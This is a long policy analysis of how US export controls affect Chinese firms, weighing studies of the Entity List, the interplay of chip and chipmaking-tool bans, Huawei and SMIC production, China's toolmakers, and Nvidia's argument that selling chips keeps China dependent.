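Listing seems to hurt a firm's business much more than its patenting. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) studied company accounts from 2012 to 2024. They work for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They found that in the five years after listing, revenue was 58 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33 percent lower and total assets 36 percent lower. The losses grew over time, with revenue down 35 percent after one year and 82 percent after five, although only firms from the earlier listings have been on the list for that long.

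The list restricts what a company can buy, so it isn't obvious why the company's sales should fall so much. The economists suggest that its products may get worse without American components, that customers may see the company as a risk, or that it may be unable to fill its orders. Revenue fell fastest at makers of computers and electronics, which fits the first and third explanations.

The solvency ratio, which measures how well a company can cover its debts, did not change significantly. This does not show that listing shrinks companies without bankrupting them, because the sample includes only firms that kept publishing accounts for at least three years after listing. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list had enough data. Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether listed firms had moved business into new companies that were not on the list. If many did, part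 of the 58 percent was sales that continued under another name.

The average firm in the sample had revenue of about 700 million yuan before it was listed. Huawei's R&D budget in 2022 was more than 200 times that, so the results are a better guide to the many smaller companies on the list than to Huawei, the company that Washington worries about most.

Several other economists conclude that being placed on the Entity List makes firms innovate more. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied companies on China's stock markets from 2017 to 2022 and found that those placed on the Entity List filed more patent applications and increased their R&D. The increase was largest where firms faced more competition and higher input costs, as one would expect if pressure drove it.

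Some studies treat a firm's placement on a US export control list as random because firms can hardly predict it. But an event can surprise a company without being random. Hayakawa and Yang found that Washington was more likely to list firms that were already more productive and received larger subsidies. If such firms would have increased their patenting anyway, comparing them with ordinary companies overstates the effect of listing.

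Hayakawa and Yang studied nearly the same kind of companies over nearly the same years, 2015 to 2022, but matched each listed firm with a similar unlisted one. They found no significant change in R&D spending, but listed firms' assets fell by about 6 percent. That drop may explain some of the earlier findings, because researchers often measure innovation by R&D as a share of assets. If a firm spends 5 on R&D and its assets shrink from 100 to 94, the share rises from 5 to 5.3 percent even though its R&D spending has not changed.

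Dividing R&D spending by revenue, as Zhang and colleagues do in one of their checks, could mislead even more. If revenue falls by 58 percent, as it did for the average firm in the MITRE study, a company that keeps its R&D budget unchanged will more than double its ratio of R&D to revenue. This can't explain the rise in patent applications that Zhang and colleagues report, but it weakens their evidence on R&D.

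The finding of no effect also has weaknesses. Hayakawa and Yang could follow firms only into the year after listing, which is too short a time for a large research programme to get going. They counted every company in a listed firm's corporate group as listed, which might dilute the effect. They also found no significant fall in assets when they used a second method. *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), the version they later published in *Economics and Politics*, reaches the same conclusion about R&D.

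### Why the results conflict

| Study | What Washington restricted | Period | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59 groups of goods | 2000–2013 | Importers of 18 groups dropped from the rule | Patents up 41%, R&D up 49% |
| Cao and colleagues | Named firms | Listings of 2013–2019 | Firms with similar patent records | Patents down 10%, or 14% adjusted for quality |
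| Zhang and colleagues | Named firms | 2017–2022 | Other companies on China's stock markets | Patents and R&D up |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Named firms and their groups | 2015–2022 | Firms similar in productivity, subsidies and ownership | R&D spending unchanged |
| Albertson and colleagues | Named firms | 2012–2024 | Unlisted firms in the same industries | Revenue down 58%; innovation not measured |

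The choice of comparison firms probably explains much of the disagreement among studies of the Entity List. Of the two studies that matched firms before measuring innovation, one found a fall and the other found no change. Zhang and colleagues used statistical controls instead and found a rise. Similarly, according to Hayakawa and Yang, an earlier study by Hu and colleagues found that listed firms spent more on R&D, but it did not correct for how the US government selects firms for the list.

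Matching doesn't rule out every other explanation. Hayakawa and Yang also cite studies by Shen and colleagues and by Anwar and colleagues, which reported more innovation at listed firms over longer periods, starting in 2007 and 1997 respectively. The United States listed few Chinese companies before 2018, mostly for links to weapons programmes. Those companies may have had military customers who would pay for research regardless of the companies' other sales.

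The trade war makes the period since 2018 harder to study. The United States put tariffs on many Chinese goods in the same year it began listing Chinese firms in large numbers. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence*, found that greater exposure to those tariffs led Chinese firms to file fewer patents. If listed firms exported more to the United States than the firms they were matched with, some of the fall that Cao and colleagues attribute to the Entity List could be due to tariffs. Their method controls for shocks that hit a whole sector in a given year, but not for differences between firms within a sector. The 2007 study largely avoids this problem because it ends before the trade war.

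Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23 percent, with the increase going to firms whose licence applications American officials presume they will deny. Without that money, R&D at these firms might have fallen. A critic can fairly count the subsidies as a consequence of the controls, because Beijing seems to have paid them in response. But if Beijing took the money from other technology companies, it sustained the listed firms' research by reducing research elsewhere in China.

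It is also unclear which of these cases the chip controls most resemble, since none of the studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 rules. Those rules restrict goods, as the 2007 rule did, but they also limit American help for chip plants, which is more like the loss of collaborators that seems to have hurt firms on the Entity List. Huawei, SMIC and YMTC are also on that list, so they face both kinds of restriction. The machines differ too, since an American lathe is much easier to replace than an EUV lithography machine.

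### More patents, less capability

All these estimates compare affected firms with other Chinese firms, which were also reacting to the controls. Suppose every firm would file 10 patents a year without controls. With controls, firms on the Entity List file 12, and unlisted firms, afraid that they will be next, file 15. Both groups patent more because of the controls, but a difference-in-differences estimate compares 12 with 15 and shows listing reducing patents by 3 per firm. YMTC began working to replace its American suppliers before any significant control applied to it, so such a comparison would have counted that effort in the unaffected group.

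The method can also err in the opposite direction, by overstating the loss. If listed firms fall from 10 patents to 8 because their customers and engineers move to unlisted Chinese rivals, and an equal number of rivals rise from 10 to 12, the method shows a loss of 4 patents per listed firm, even though China's total hasn't changed. Albertson and colleagues cite a study by He and Lyu, who found that when Washington lists one company in a Chinese business group, others in the group innovate more. Some of the research that a listed firm loses may therefore have moved to a sister company.

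Patents are an imperfect measure even of a single firm's research. For years Chinese local governments paid companies to file them, so applications can rise because companies want the money. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that granted patents also rose. Patenting can also fall when research hasn't. Cao and colleagues point out that a listed company may lose foreign customers and so have less reason to patent abroad. A firm secretly developing a substitute for an American machine may also prefer not to patent it, because a patent would publish the design.

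Weighting patents by citations helps to filter out trivial ones, but it can also understate the quality of a listed firm's patents. Inventors tend to cite work they know about, so if Americans stop working with the firm and pay less attention to its patents, those patents will collect fewer citations even if they are as good as before. This could explain part of the gap between the 9.9 and 14.0 percent declines.

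A more basic problem is that research can be a burden the controls impose on the target as well as a benefit to it. Suppose a factory used to buy an American milling machine for $1 million. It can't get one any more, so it spends $3 million developing its own, which cuts less accurately, and files five patents in the process. By the usual measures it has become much more innovative, but it has less money and a worse machine. The investment may still pay off later, but the patents will look much the same either way.

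The firms in the 2007 study show some signs of this. While their patenting rose, their sales fell 3.4 percent and their capital fell 5.7 percent relative to the comparison firms, and they were still importing far less of the controlled equipment. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity. Albertson and colleagues see a similar pattern at firms on the Entity List. The value of these firms' intangible assets, which include patents, fell sharply after listing. It partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years, possibly because the firms had begun to patent more, but their revenue kept falling.

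The firm studies give some support to the idea that losing American goods makes companies try harder, but they contain no data on how many chips those companies can make. Even if a Chinese toolmaker patents a better light source for a lithography machine, a factory still has to combine it with lenses, stages and software, run the machine day and night, and get enough working chips from each wafer.

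## How bans on chips and bans on chipmaking tools interact

The American ban on AI chips tends to raise Chinese chip output because it gives Chinese chip designers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The ban on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory tends to lower output by limiting how many chips those designers can get made. The effect of each ban therefore depends on whether the other is in force, though people on both sides of the debate often discuss them as one policy.

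### The four combinations

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese companies want 100 AI chips a year. If they can buy American chips, they buy only 20 from Chinese firms. If they can't, they buy every Chinese chip they can get. Chinese factories can make 80 chips a year with foreign tools and memory, but only 30 without. Chinese output is the smaller of what customers will buy and what factories can make.

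| | Tools and memory sold to China | Tools and memory banned |
|---|---|---|
| **American chips sold to China** | 20, limited by customers | 20, limited by customers |
| **American chips banned** | 80, limited by factories | 30, limited by factories |

The chip ban raises Chinese output by 60 chips if China can buy foreign tools, but by only 10 if it can't. The tool ban doesn't change Chinese output while American chips are on sale, because Chinese factories have spare capacity. Once Washington bans the chips, the tool ban cuts Chinese output by 50.

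Banning chips while selling chipmaking tools is the riskiest combination for the United States, because it gives Chinese chip designers a protected market and access to the world's best machines to supply it. The ban still reduces China's computing power at first, leaving it with, say, 80 chips instead of 100. But it could backfire later, because the designers' sales pay for new factories, which can also buy foreign machines.

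If the United States bans sales of both chips and chipmaking tools to China, Chinese chip output can grow only as fast as Chinese toolmakers and memory makers improve. If it sells chips but bans tools, as Lewis recommended, Chinese chip designers have few customers and little manufacturing capacity, but China can buy all the American chips it can afford.

The example leaves out two responses. Beijing can create a protected market itself by telling companies not to buy from Nvidia. The tool ban also gives Chinese toolmakers new customers, just as the chip ban does for chip designers, so the figure of 30 will rise. In terms of chip output, the tool ban backfires if that figure eventually exceeds what the factories would have made with a free choice of machines.

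The scheme also depends on stopping foreign foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. Otherwise Chinese designers could fill their protected market with chips made in Taiwan, and the tool ban would hardly matter. This restriction has leaked badly. According to McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024. (A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer.)

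### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes, so analysts have to estimate the number. For 2025, McGuire cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000, a range of 200,000 to 300,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. For 2026, he assumes one million in his middle case and two million in a deliberately generous one. He chose the 2026 numbers to show that even a high figure would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia, so they are not really forecasts.

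American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), which argues that the controls have failed, puts an upper bound of three million AI chips a year on all Chinese designers together, based on 100,000 wafers with 30 working dies each. But it also says China's advanced plants could be processing close to 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would give about 36 million dies a year. The bound therefore holds only if no more than about a twelfth of that capacity goes to AI chips. Each Huawei Ascend 910C uses two dies, so three million dies would make only 1.5 million of those chips, which is within McGuire's range.

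A reasonable guess is therefore that Huawei will produce one to two million chips in 2026, at least two and a half times its 2025 output. Not all of that would be evidence of Chinese manufacturing skill, because the dies that TSMC made could alone supply nearly 1.5 million 910Cs. McGuire thinks most or even all of the dies in Huawei's recent chips may have come from TSMC.

Huawei's designs are moving faster than its production. At its annual conference in September 2026, the company moved up the training version of its next major chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). McGuire had expected the chip at the end of 2027. At the same event, Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

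The other designers are short of capacity too. TMTPost's *Huawei 43%, Cambricon 11%* (2026), a Chinese article from July, describes 15 AI chip companies competing for SMIC's advanced production lines, with Huawei taking 43 percent of the capacity and Cambricon, its largest Chinese rival, 11 percent. This matches the example, in which Washington's banning both chips and tools leaves designers limited by production capacity and no longer by a lack of customers.

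A high market share can hide low output. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported that the two companies were set to dominate sales for Chinese AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* relays an even stronger prediction. These figures show that the chip ban and Beijing's pressure on buyers have protected the market, but not how large that market is. Chinese firms could supply 90 percent of it because they make a lot of chips or because Nvidia sells very few there.

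### SMIC's factories

SMIC makes its most advanced chips at two plants in Shanghai. American Affairs estimates that SMIC has bought enough lithography machines from ASML to process about 35,000 wafers a month at each plant, and that one plant probably reached that level in 2025. These are the older deep ultraviolet machines, which SMIC uses for chips of the 7-nanometre generation and a few of the 5-nanometre generation. Whether SMIC could make 5-nanometre chips in volume was still disputed in early 2026. The rest of the 100,000 wafers would come from another foundry, Hua Hong, and from Huawei's own new plants.

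American Affairs reports that yields, the share of dies that work, are still low for the Ascend chips because their dies are large. A single flaw can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to have one. If 90 percent of small dies work and flaws fall at random, only about 53 percent of dies with six times the area will work. A factory that makes phone chips profitably can therefore struggle with AI chips.

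Yet low yields and a shortage of wafers can't easily explain the whole shortfall. If SMIC processed 70,000 advanced wafers a month and got 30 working AI dies from each, it could make about 25 million dies a year, enough for more than 12 million 910Cs. Huawei's phone chips take some of the wafers, and the plants may also run below capacity or get far fewer than 30 working dies per wafer. But something else is probably limiting output too, most likely memory.

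### High-bandwidth memory

SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million dies manufactured in 2025, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. At two dies per chip, that would have been enough dies for 750,000 chips, so the memory shortage may have reduced Huawei's output by well over half. The United States did not restrict this memory until December 2024, more than two years after it restricted AI chips, and Chinese firms could stockpile it in the meantime.

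ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's best hope of making its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). American Affairs calls it the only company in mainland China with a well-documented path to making meaningful quantities, and expects most of its HBM output in 2026 to be the older HBM2 and HBM2E generations. CXMT also wants to start mass-producing the next generation, HBM3, in 2026, but American Affairs expects only a limited early supply. YMTC also plans to make HBM, though it will probably spend 2026 learning to make the underlying memory chips.

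High-bandwidth memory is hard to make because the manufacturer has to stack several memory chips and connect them vertically, and every layer has to work. If each of eight layers has a 95 percent chance of working, only 66 percent of stacks will work. American Affairs warns that forecasts for China are often too high because they count factory space for memory chips as if it were finished, tested stacks. This complicates its own argument, because it suggests that the ban on memory is limiting China's output of AI chips, whatever effect the tool controls have.

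### Lithography

China still has no EUV machine that can make chips for sale. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project led by Huawei, with help from former ASML engineers, had built a prototype in Shenzhen that could generate EUV light. The report suggested that the prototype would not produce working chips in volume before 2030. American Affairs suggests this could happen sooner and mentions industry observers who say the prototype has been complete for almost two years, but it also says nobody outside the project has seen proof.

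The prototype makes EUV light by firing lasers at molten tin, but making the light is only one part of the problem. Ordinary lenses absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with extremely precise mirrors in a vacuum, and stray tin can quickly spoil the mirrors. Engineers have to keep the wafer, the mirrors and the light source aligned for as long as the machine runs. They also need masks, the plates that carry the chip's pattern, and suitable light-sensitive coatings. Two companies, one owned by Intel and the other Japanese, lead the market for the machines that draw the finest patterns on masks, and no Chinese firm is known to make an equivalent.

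Chinese engineers are also still working on the older generation, deep ultraviolet machines. In early 2026 SMIC appeared to be testing one for 28-nanometre chips, made by a Chinese company half-owned by SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei. China's 2015 roadmap had called for such a machine before 2025.

### How much of the tool market Chinese firms have won

Allen calculated that Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, measured by value, and cited a Bernstein estimate of 15 percent. The newest comparable figure, about 23 percent for 2025, comes from JW Insights, a Chinese chip research firm, as reported by Lee Hyung-doo (2026) in South Korea's Electronic Times. Another research firm, MIR, puts the share of wafer-processing tools at 21 percent in 2025, according to Xinzhixun's *Domestic Share Doubles in Four Years* (2026), a Chinese article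 based on Nikkei reporting. Caixin Global (2025) reported 21 percent for the second quarter of 2025 and up to 40 percent on new production lines.

| Estimate | What it measures | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | Purchases by value | – | 9.6% (2023) |
| Bernstein | Share of the home market | – | 15% (2023) |
| MIR | Purchases of wafer-processing tools by value | 10% (2021) | 21% (2025) |
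| JW Insights | Purchases by value | – | 23% (2025) |
| JW Insights | Machines installed | 25% (2024) | 35% (2025) |

Depending on the baseline, the Chinese share either rose by about half in two years or more than doubled. But the firms clearly count differently, since MIR puts the share at 10 percent two years before Allen puts it at 9.6. It is safer to rely on MIR's own series, which shows the share doubling in four years.

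The 35 percent figure may count only machines that factories installed during the year. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, gives it as the share of installed tools, and Lee explains that it covers equipment already in the plants. But a rise from 25 to 35 percent in a single year is hard to believe for a whole country's stock of machines. If a fifth of the machines in place at the end of 2025 had arrived that year, three quarters of the new arrivals would have had to be Chinese. Chinese machines also tend to be cheaper, so their share of the machines is larger than their share of the spending.

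These averages don't show whether a plant could run without foreign machines, because a plant that can buy Chinese machines for nine steps out of ten can still be unable to make a chip. According to MIR, Chinese firms' share of their home market for etching tools rose from 10 percent in 2021 to 37 percent in 2025. In lithography they have barely started. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, puts China's share of the world market in 2025 at 10.2 percent for etching and cleaning tools, 9.8 percent for deposition tools and 0.2 percent for lithography tools.

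CSET's data leave out tools that a conglomerate makes solely for its own use, so the 0.2 percent figure may understate how far Huawei's affiliates have progressed.

### The machines China bought in advance

Chinese factories had plenty of warning about the tool controls. Officials had said since 2022 that they would update the rules every year, so factories had good reason to buy machines while they still could. Allen found that the three biggest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. In July 2024 the heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had. Allen takes this to mean that many machines had not yet been installed.

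Caixin Global reports that China bought $38 billion of chipmaking products from the five leading foreign suppliers in 2024. Some were machines for making older chips, which the rules allow China to buy. But many etching and deposition tools work for both old and new chips, and Allen thinks Chinese firms are probably trying to use unrestricted tools on their advanced lines. Huawei's new plants use some ASML machines from 2023 and 2024. American Affairs says Huawei bought them through various channels, probably including front companies.

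Washington has restricted both chips and chipmaking tools since October 2022. But for the next two years the result was closer to the worst combination for Washington, because American AI chips were restricted while foreign tools still reached China in large numbers.

The stockpile also makes it harder to judge how well the tool controls are working. SMIC's current capacity depends heavily on machines it bought before the rules tightened, so a rise in its output in 2026 wouldn't be evidence that Chinese toolmakers had replaced foreign ones. The full effect of the controls may come later, as the stored machines run out and the older ones need parts and engineers that foreign suppliers can no longer provide.

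The buying rush seems to be over. China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue fell from half in the second quarter of 2024 to 27 percent in early 2026. Chinese factories spent about as much on equipment in 2025 as in 2024, roughly $49 billion, so Chinese toolmakers gained that year by winning orders, not just because factories were stockpiling fewer foreign tools.

### Whether the tool controls sped up Chinese toolmakers

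American Affairs says the October 2022 controls added "rocket fuel" to toolmakers' efforts to get into leading Chinese factories. It expects that by 2028 every new Chinese plant will be able to run with half its tools made in China, even without state support, which it says would have been inconceivable in 2022. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* explains that the controls aligned what Chinese factories wanted to buy with what Chinese toolmakers planned to make, which gave the toolmakers the customers they had lacked.

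The factories that lost the most access offer the best evidence for this. YMTC has been without American tools since 2022. According to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li 2026), it now aims for 70 percent Chinese tools, though its most advanced memory still depends on foreign ones. That target is well above every estimate for Chinese factories as a whole. CXMT lost access to American tools in January 2025 and, according to American Affairs, has since been a key incubator for Chinese toolmakers. Both companies make memory, which is somewhat easier to make than processors, so SMIC, which makes processors, might not be able to switch to Chinese tools as quickly.

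Some of the timing fits too. CSET found in an earlier study that China's world share of wafer-polishing tools rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, the first full year of the countrywide controls. Its share of deposition tools rose by about one percentage point a year between 2019 and 2024, then by 2.4 points in 2025.

But the Chinese toolmakers' growth, though fast, shows no clear change of pace. Allen's data on their research spending show no surge after October 2022, and he suggests that the will to replace foreign tools was already so strong by then that more pressure could add little. Yole Group, a market research firm, puts Chinese toolmakers' sales growth at 30 to 40 percent a year over five years, against about 10 percent for their Western and Japanese competitors. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports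 that nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers grew by 13.9 to 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026.

By MIR's figures, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 10 to 21 percent for wafer-processing tools between 2021 and 2025, and from 19 to 36 percent for tools that test and package finished chips. Both shares roughly doubled, although American controls mostly target wafer processing, the earlier stage. If the controls were the main cause of China's progress, its toolmakers should have gained much more in wafer processing. The comparison doesn't prove that the controls had no effect, because testing and packaging tools are easier to make, and factories afraid of a cut-off might replace those as well. But it suggests that Chinese toolmakers would have gained a lot of market share without the controls.

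CSET's latest data suggest the opposite. In 2025 China's world share rose in several kinds of wafer-processing tools but fell in all the major categories of assembly, testing and packaging tools. But one year's change is weaker evidence than MIR's four years of data, and world shares also depend on how fast foreign factories are buying tools.

The newest figures are also harder to interpret because of a worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment, which Lee considers partly responsible for the recent demand for Chinese tools. A factory that can't get a machine from Tokyo Electron in time may buy a Chinese one regardless of American policy. Chinese toolmakers have record orders stretching into 2027, mostly because of investment in AI, but Li reports in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that slow deliveries of components could delay their revenue. The American ban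 on parts may be contributing to those delays, but a shortage could cause them on its own.

Chinese toolmakers' profits are also low for companies with a captive market. Hsiao found that their gross margins mostly didn't rise with their sales, and that the two largest jumps in reported profit came in large part from items unrelated to selling equipment. The companies may be undercutting one another, or paying more for Chinese components that replace American ones. Either way, they have less money for research than one would expect from their sales.

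A report covered by Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, makes a broader version of the critics' claim. Any such finding depends heavily on what counts as closing a choke point. A Chinese company might have shown a working sample, sold a few machines, or become able to supply a whole industry, and only the last would free a factory from foreign suppliers. The finding also requires an estimate of which choke points China would have closed without the controls.

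The controls probably brought Chinese toolmakers customers sooner than they would otherwise have had them, mainly for tools they could already nearly make. In lithography, Chinese toolmakers have so far achieved very little, even though Chinese factories would have welcomed a local supplier and toolmakers had a guaranteed customer.

### Half measures and wide bans

Allen argues that half measures in tool controls bring "nearly all of the costs" of strict ones and comparatively few of the benefits. He attributes most of the costs to lost trust. Once Chinese factories expect more bans, they look for replacements even for machines they can still legally buy. Allen's industry sources told him that some Chinese customers now require foreign toolmakers to remove all American citizens from their supply chains. The benefits, in his account, depend on what China can't get, so a loophole for one supplier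 or one type of machine can cancel most of them.

The 2019 ban on EUV machines gave China reason to expect that it might lose access to lithography altogether, but it did not stop SMIC from making 7-nanometre chips. For several years afterwards, ASML could still sell SMIC its best deep ultraviolet machines, which use an older technology. SMIC used them to make the 7-nanometre chips that now go into Huawei's products.

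CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* agrees that the loss of trust is harmful, but attributes it to overly broad controls. It argues that Washington restricted American toolmakers much more broadly than its allies restricted theirs, and that this "turbocharged" China's effort to stop using any American tools. Chinese factories could no longer rely on American suppliers, so they began designing them out of their production lines. On this view, a stricter version of the same controls would have sent even more customers to Chinese toolmakers.

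Allen and the critics disagree less than it seems, because a control can be partial in two ways. It can cover a few machines completely, as the EUV ban does, or cover many but leave other suppliers free to sell them. Allen's argument works best against controls with gaps, while the critics' works best against wide ones, especially where Chinese companies can already make a passable substitute. A narrow but complete ban on the machines that are hardest to make avoids much of both problems, since a factory needs every type of machine and lacking just one can hold it back.

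Chinese factories have partly worked around the limits on lithography by printing fine patterns in several passes on older machines. Each extra pass requires more etching and deposition, and the tools for those steps are the ones Chinese companies make best. American Affairs says Chinese toolmakers have already adapted their machines to this method. If Washington restricted only lithography, SMIC could compensate by buying the world's best etching and deposition tools. If Washington restricts those tools too, SMIC has to use worse ones for now, but Naura and other Chinese toolmakers gain the customer they most need.

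## Whether selling chips would slow China's own industry

If the American ban on AI chips helps Huawei by sending it customers, selling those chips to China should win some of them back. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told investors in May 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position". A senator read the line back to him at a hearing on December 3, 2026, according to the partial transcript *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued much the same in July 2025, saying Washington shouldn't hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could win a large part of it with a weaker chip. Nvidia has a lot to gain from this argument, since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

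Huang repeated the argument in remarks prepared for two House committees on December 1, 2026. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he said restrictions could give Huawei a protected market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards, and that America must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G". The 5G comparison fits his argument poorly, because Huawei became a leader in 5G before 2019, while it could still buy American chips freely.

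He was more cautious in the Senate two days later. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he didn't mention Huawei. He said that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, but also that America should get the best chips first and more of them than any other country. The senators mostly wanted to talk about smuggling. In her opening statement, transcribed in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. She later asked whether Nvidia had been accurate about military risks when it applied for export licences. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), Huang replied that the company had argued that China's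 military was unlikely to depend on American technology.

That reply is hard to reconcile with the idea of keeping China dependent on American chips. If the Chinese army avoids those chips because Washington could cut it off, a government that considers AI vital has the same reason to steer its companies away from them.

### Nvidia's forecasts for Huawei

In 2025 Nvidia gave the US government a report on Huawei, which The Wire China has reviewed. Nvidia warned that "Huawei production and sales will soar" if Nvidia stayed out of China, and that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity would let Huawei meet global demand for AI chips. Nvidia estimated that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025 and that SMIC would be making several million of Huawei's older 910B chips by 2027.

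Nvidia's figure for 2025 was higher than most. Other estimates range from the US government's 200,000 to about 800,000, and Rhodium Group notes that the high ones include dies from TSMC. Even a million chips would not have met world demand. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 800,000 of the better 910C chips would have had only 5.3 percent of the processing power of Nvidia's output that year. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on chip policy, asked why Huawei would have turned to TSMC for its stockpile if its Chinese suppliers could make that many chips.

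Huawei's capacity matters because American sales can slow its production only if they take customers it could have supplied. In the previous section's invented example, Chinese companies want 100 AI chips a year, and Chinese factories can make 30 without foreign tools. If Washington licenses 40 American chips, buyers still want 60 more, so the factories sell all 30 of theirs. Chinese output falls only if Washington licenses more than 70. Even unlimited American sales would cut Chinese output by only 10 chips a year, compared with 60 if the factories had foreign tools.

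The better the tool controls work, the less Chinese chip production there is for chip sales to displace. Nvidia's argument holds only if Huawei has plenty of manufacturing capacity, and McGuire says the tool controls are a large part of the reason it doesn't.

The example leaves out prices and plans for new factories. Through these, sales of American chips could still hurt a Chinese company that sells every chip it makes, and they are the best reasons to think so. If Huawei's customers can buy an H200 instead, Huawei has to charge less, which leaves it less money for research. It may also build fewer factories if it expects to compete with Nvidia when they open.

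### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

The dependence argument relies on lock-in, where customers stay with a supplier because switching is expensive. Nvidia's main source of lock-in is its programming software, CUDA. An AI chip has thousands of small processing units that work at the same time. CUDA lets programmers divide a calculation among them, and includes large libraries of ready-made code for common tasks, such as multiplying the tables of numbers inside an AI model. Nvidia built CUDA for its own chips and has refined it for nearly two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much newer.

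Most developers rarely write CUDA code themselves. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls CUDA routines and can call Huawei's instead. Moving a small, standard model to Huawei's chips may therefore take only a few changes.

Large models need much more work. Engineers have to rewrite any routines they tuned by hand for Nvidia's chips and make sure Huawei's chips support the number formats the model uses. They usually have to divide the model among the chips differently, because Huawei's chips have different amounts of memory and are connected differently. Then they check that the model gives the same answers as before. If it doesn't, they may have to find the fault in software that few other people have used.

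Training a model is harder to move to Chinese chips than running a finished one, because a training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks and small numerical errors can ruin it. DeepSeek, for example, still depended on American chips for training in 2025 while it adapted its models to run on Chinese ones, according to *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, a Just Security article that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also published.

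Much of the cost of switching is the same however many chips a company buys, so lock-in is weaker for big buyers. Suppose switching costs $20 million in engineers' time and saves a company 10 percent of its chip spending, through lower prices or by ending the need to prepare for the next American ban. A company that spends $1 billion a year on chips would recover the cost in about ten weeks, while a start-up that spends $5 million a year would need 40 years.

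China's largest technology companies buy most of its chips, though start-ups far outnumber them. Many small developers rent computing power from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which choose the hardware and can do much of the work of converting software to run on it once for all their customers. Nvidia could therefore keep most Chinese programmers loyal and still lose most of its Chinese sales.

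A Just Security article argues that Chinese developers can probably become less dependent on Nvidia, since two large American developers did so without any government pushing them. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia's chips but has shifted most of its computing to other hardware, including Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Google also trains its Gemini models on TPUs.

The examples show that a rich company can leave CUDA, but leaving was easier for these two than it is for a Chinese developer. They moved to good chips made in large numbers by the world's best foundry, and Google had designed its own. A Chinese developer has to move to slower chips that Huawei can't make enough of. Huawei is trying to make the switch easier with software that would let programs written for CUDA run on its Ascend chips. Rhodium Group compares this to Huawei's approach in phones, where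 it kept its operating system compatible with Android apps until it had enough apps of its own, and dropped Android completely in 2024.

Saari (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia's Geopolitical Strategy*, combines these considerations in a "Nvidia master equation". Under this equation, a Chinese company leaves Nvidia when the danger it sees in depending on an American supplier outweighs the performance it would lose plus the cost of switching. Better American chips therefore make companies more likely to stay, while better Chinese chips and software that makes switching easier make them more likely to leave.

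### What happened after Washington allowed sales

The H20 and H200 permissions were a partial test of the argument. In July 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would license H20 sales to China, and in August it issued the licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then, members of Congress had proposed mandatory location tracking for exported chips, there was talk of remote kill switches, and Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia to explain. Chinese officials were also insulted by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's talk of addiction, which recalled the Opium Wars. In Saari's terms, Washington raised the threshold by offering better chips, but then raised the danger by more.

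China's 2024 energy-efficiency rules technically barred companies from installing Nvidia's H20 chip, though officials did not necessarily enforce them. On September 17, 2025, China's internet regulator banned companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

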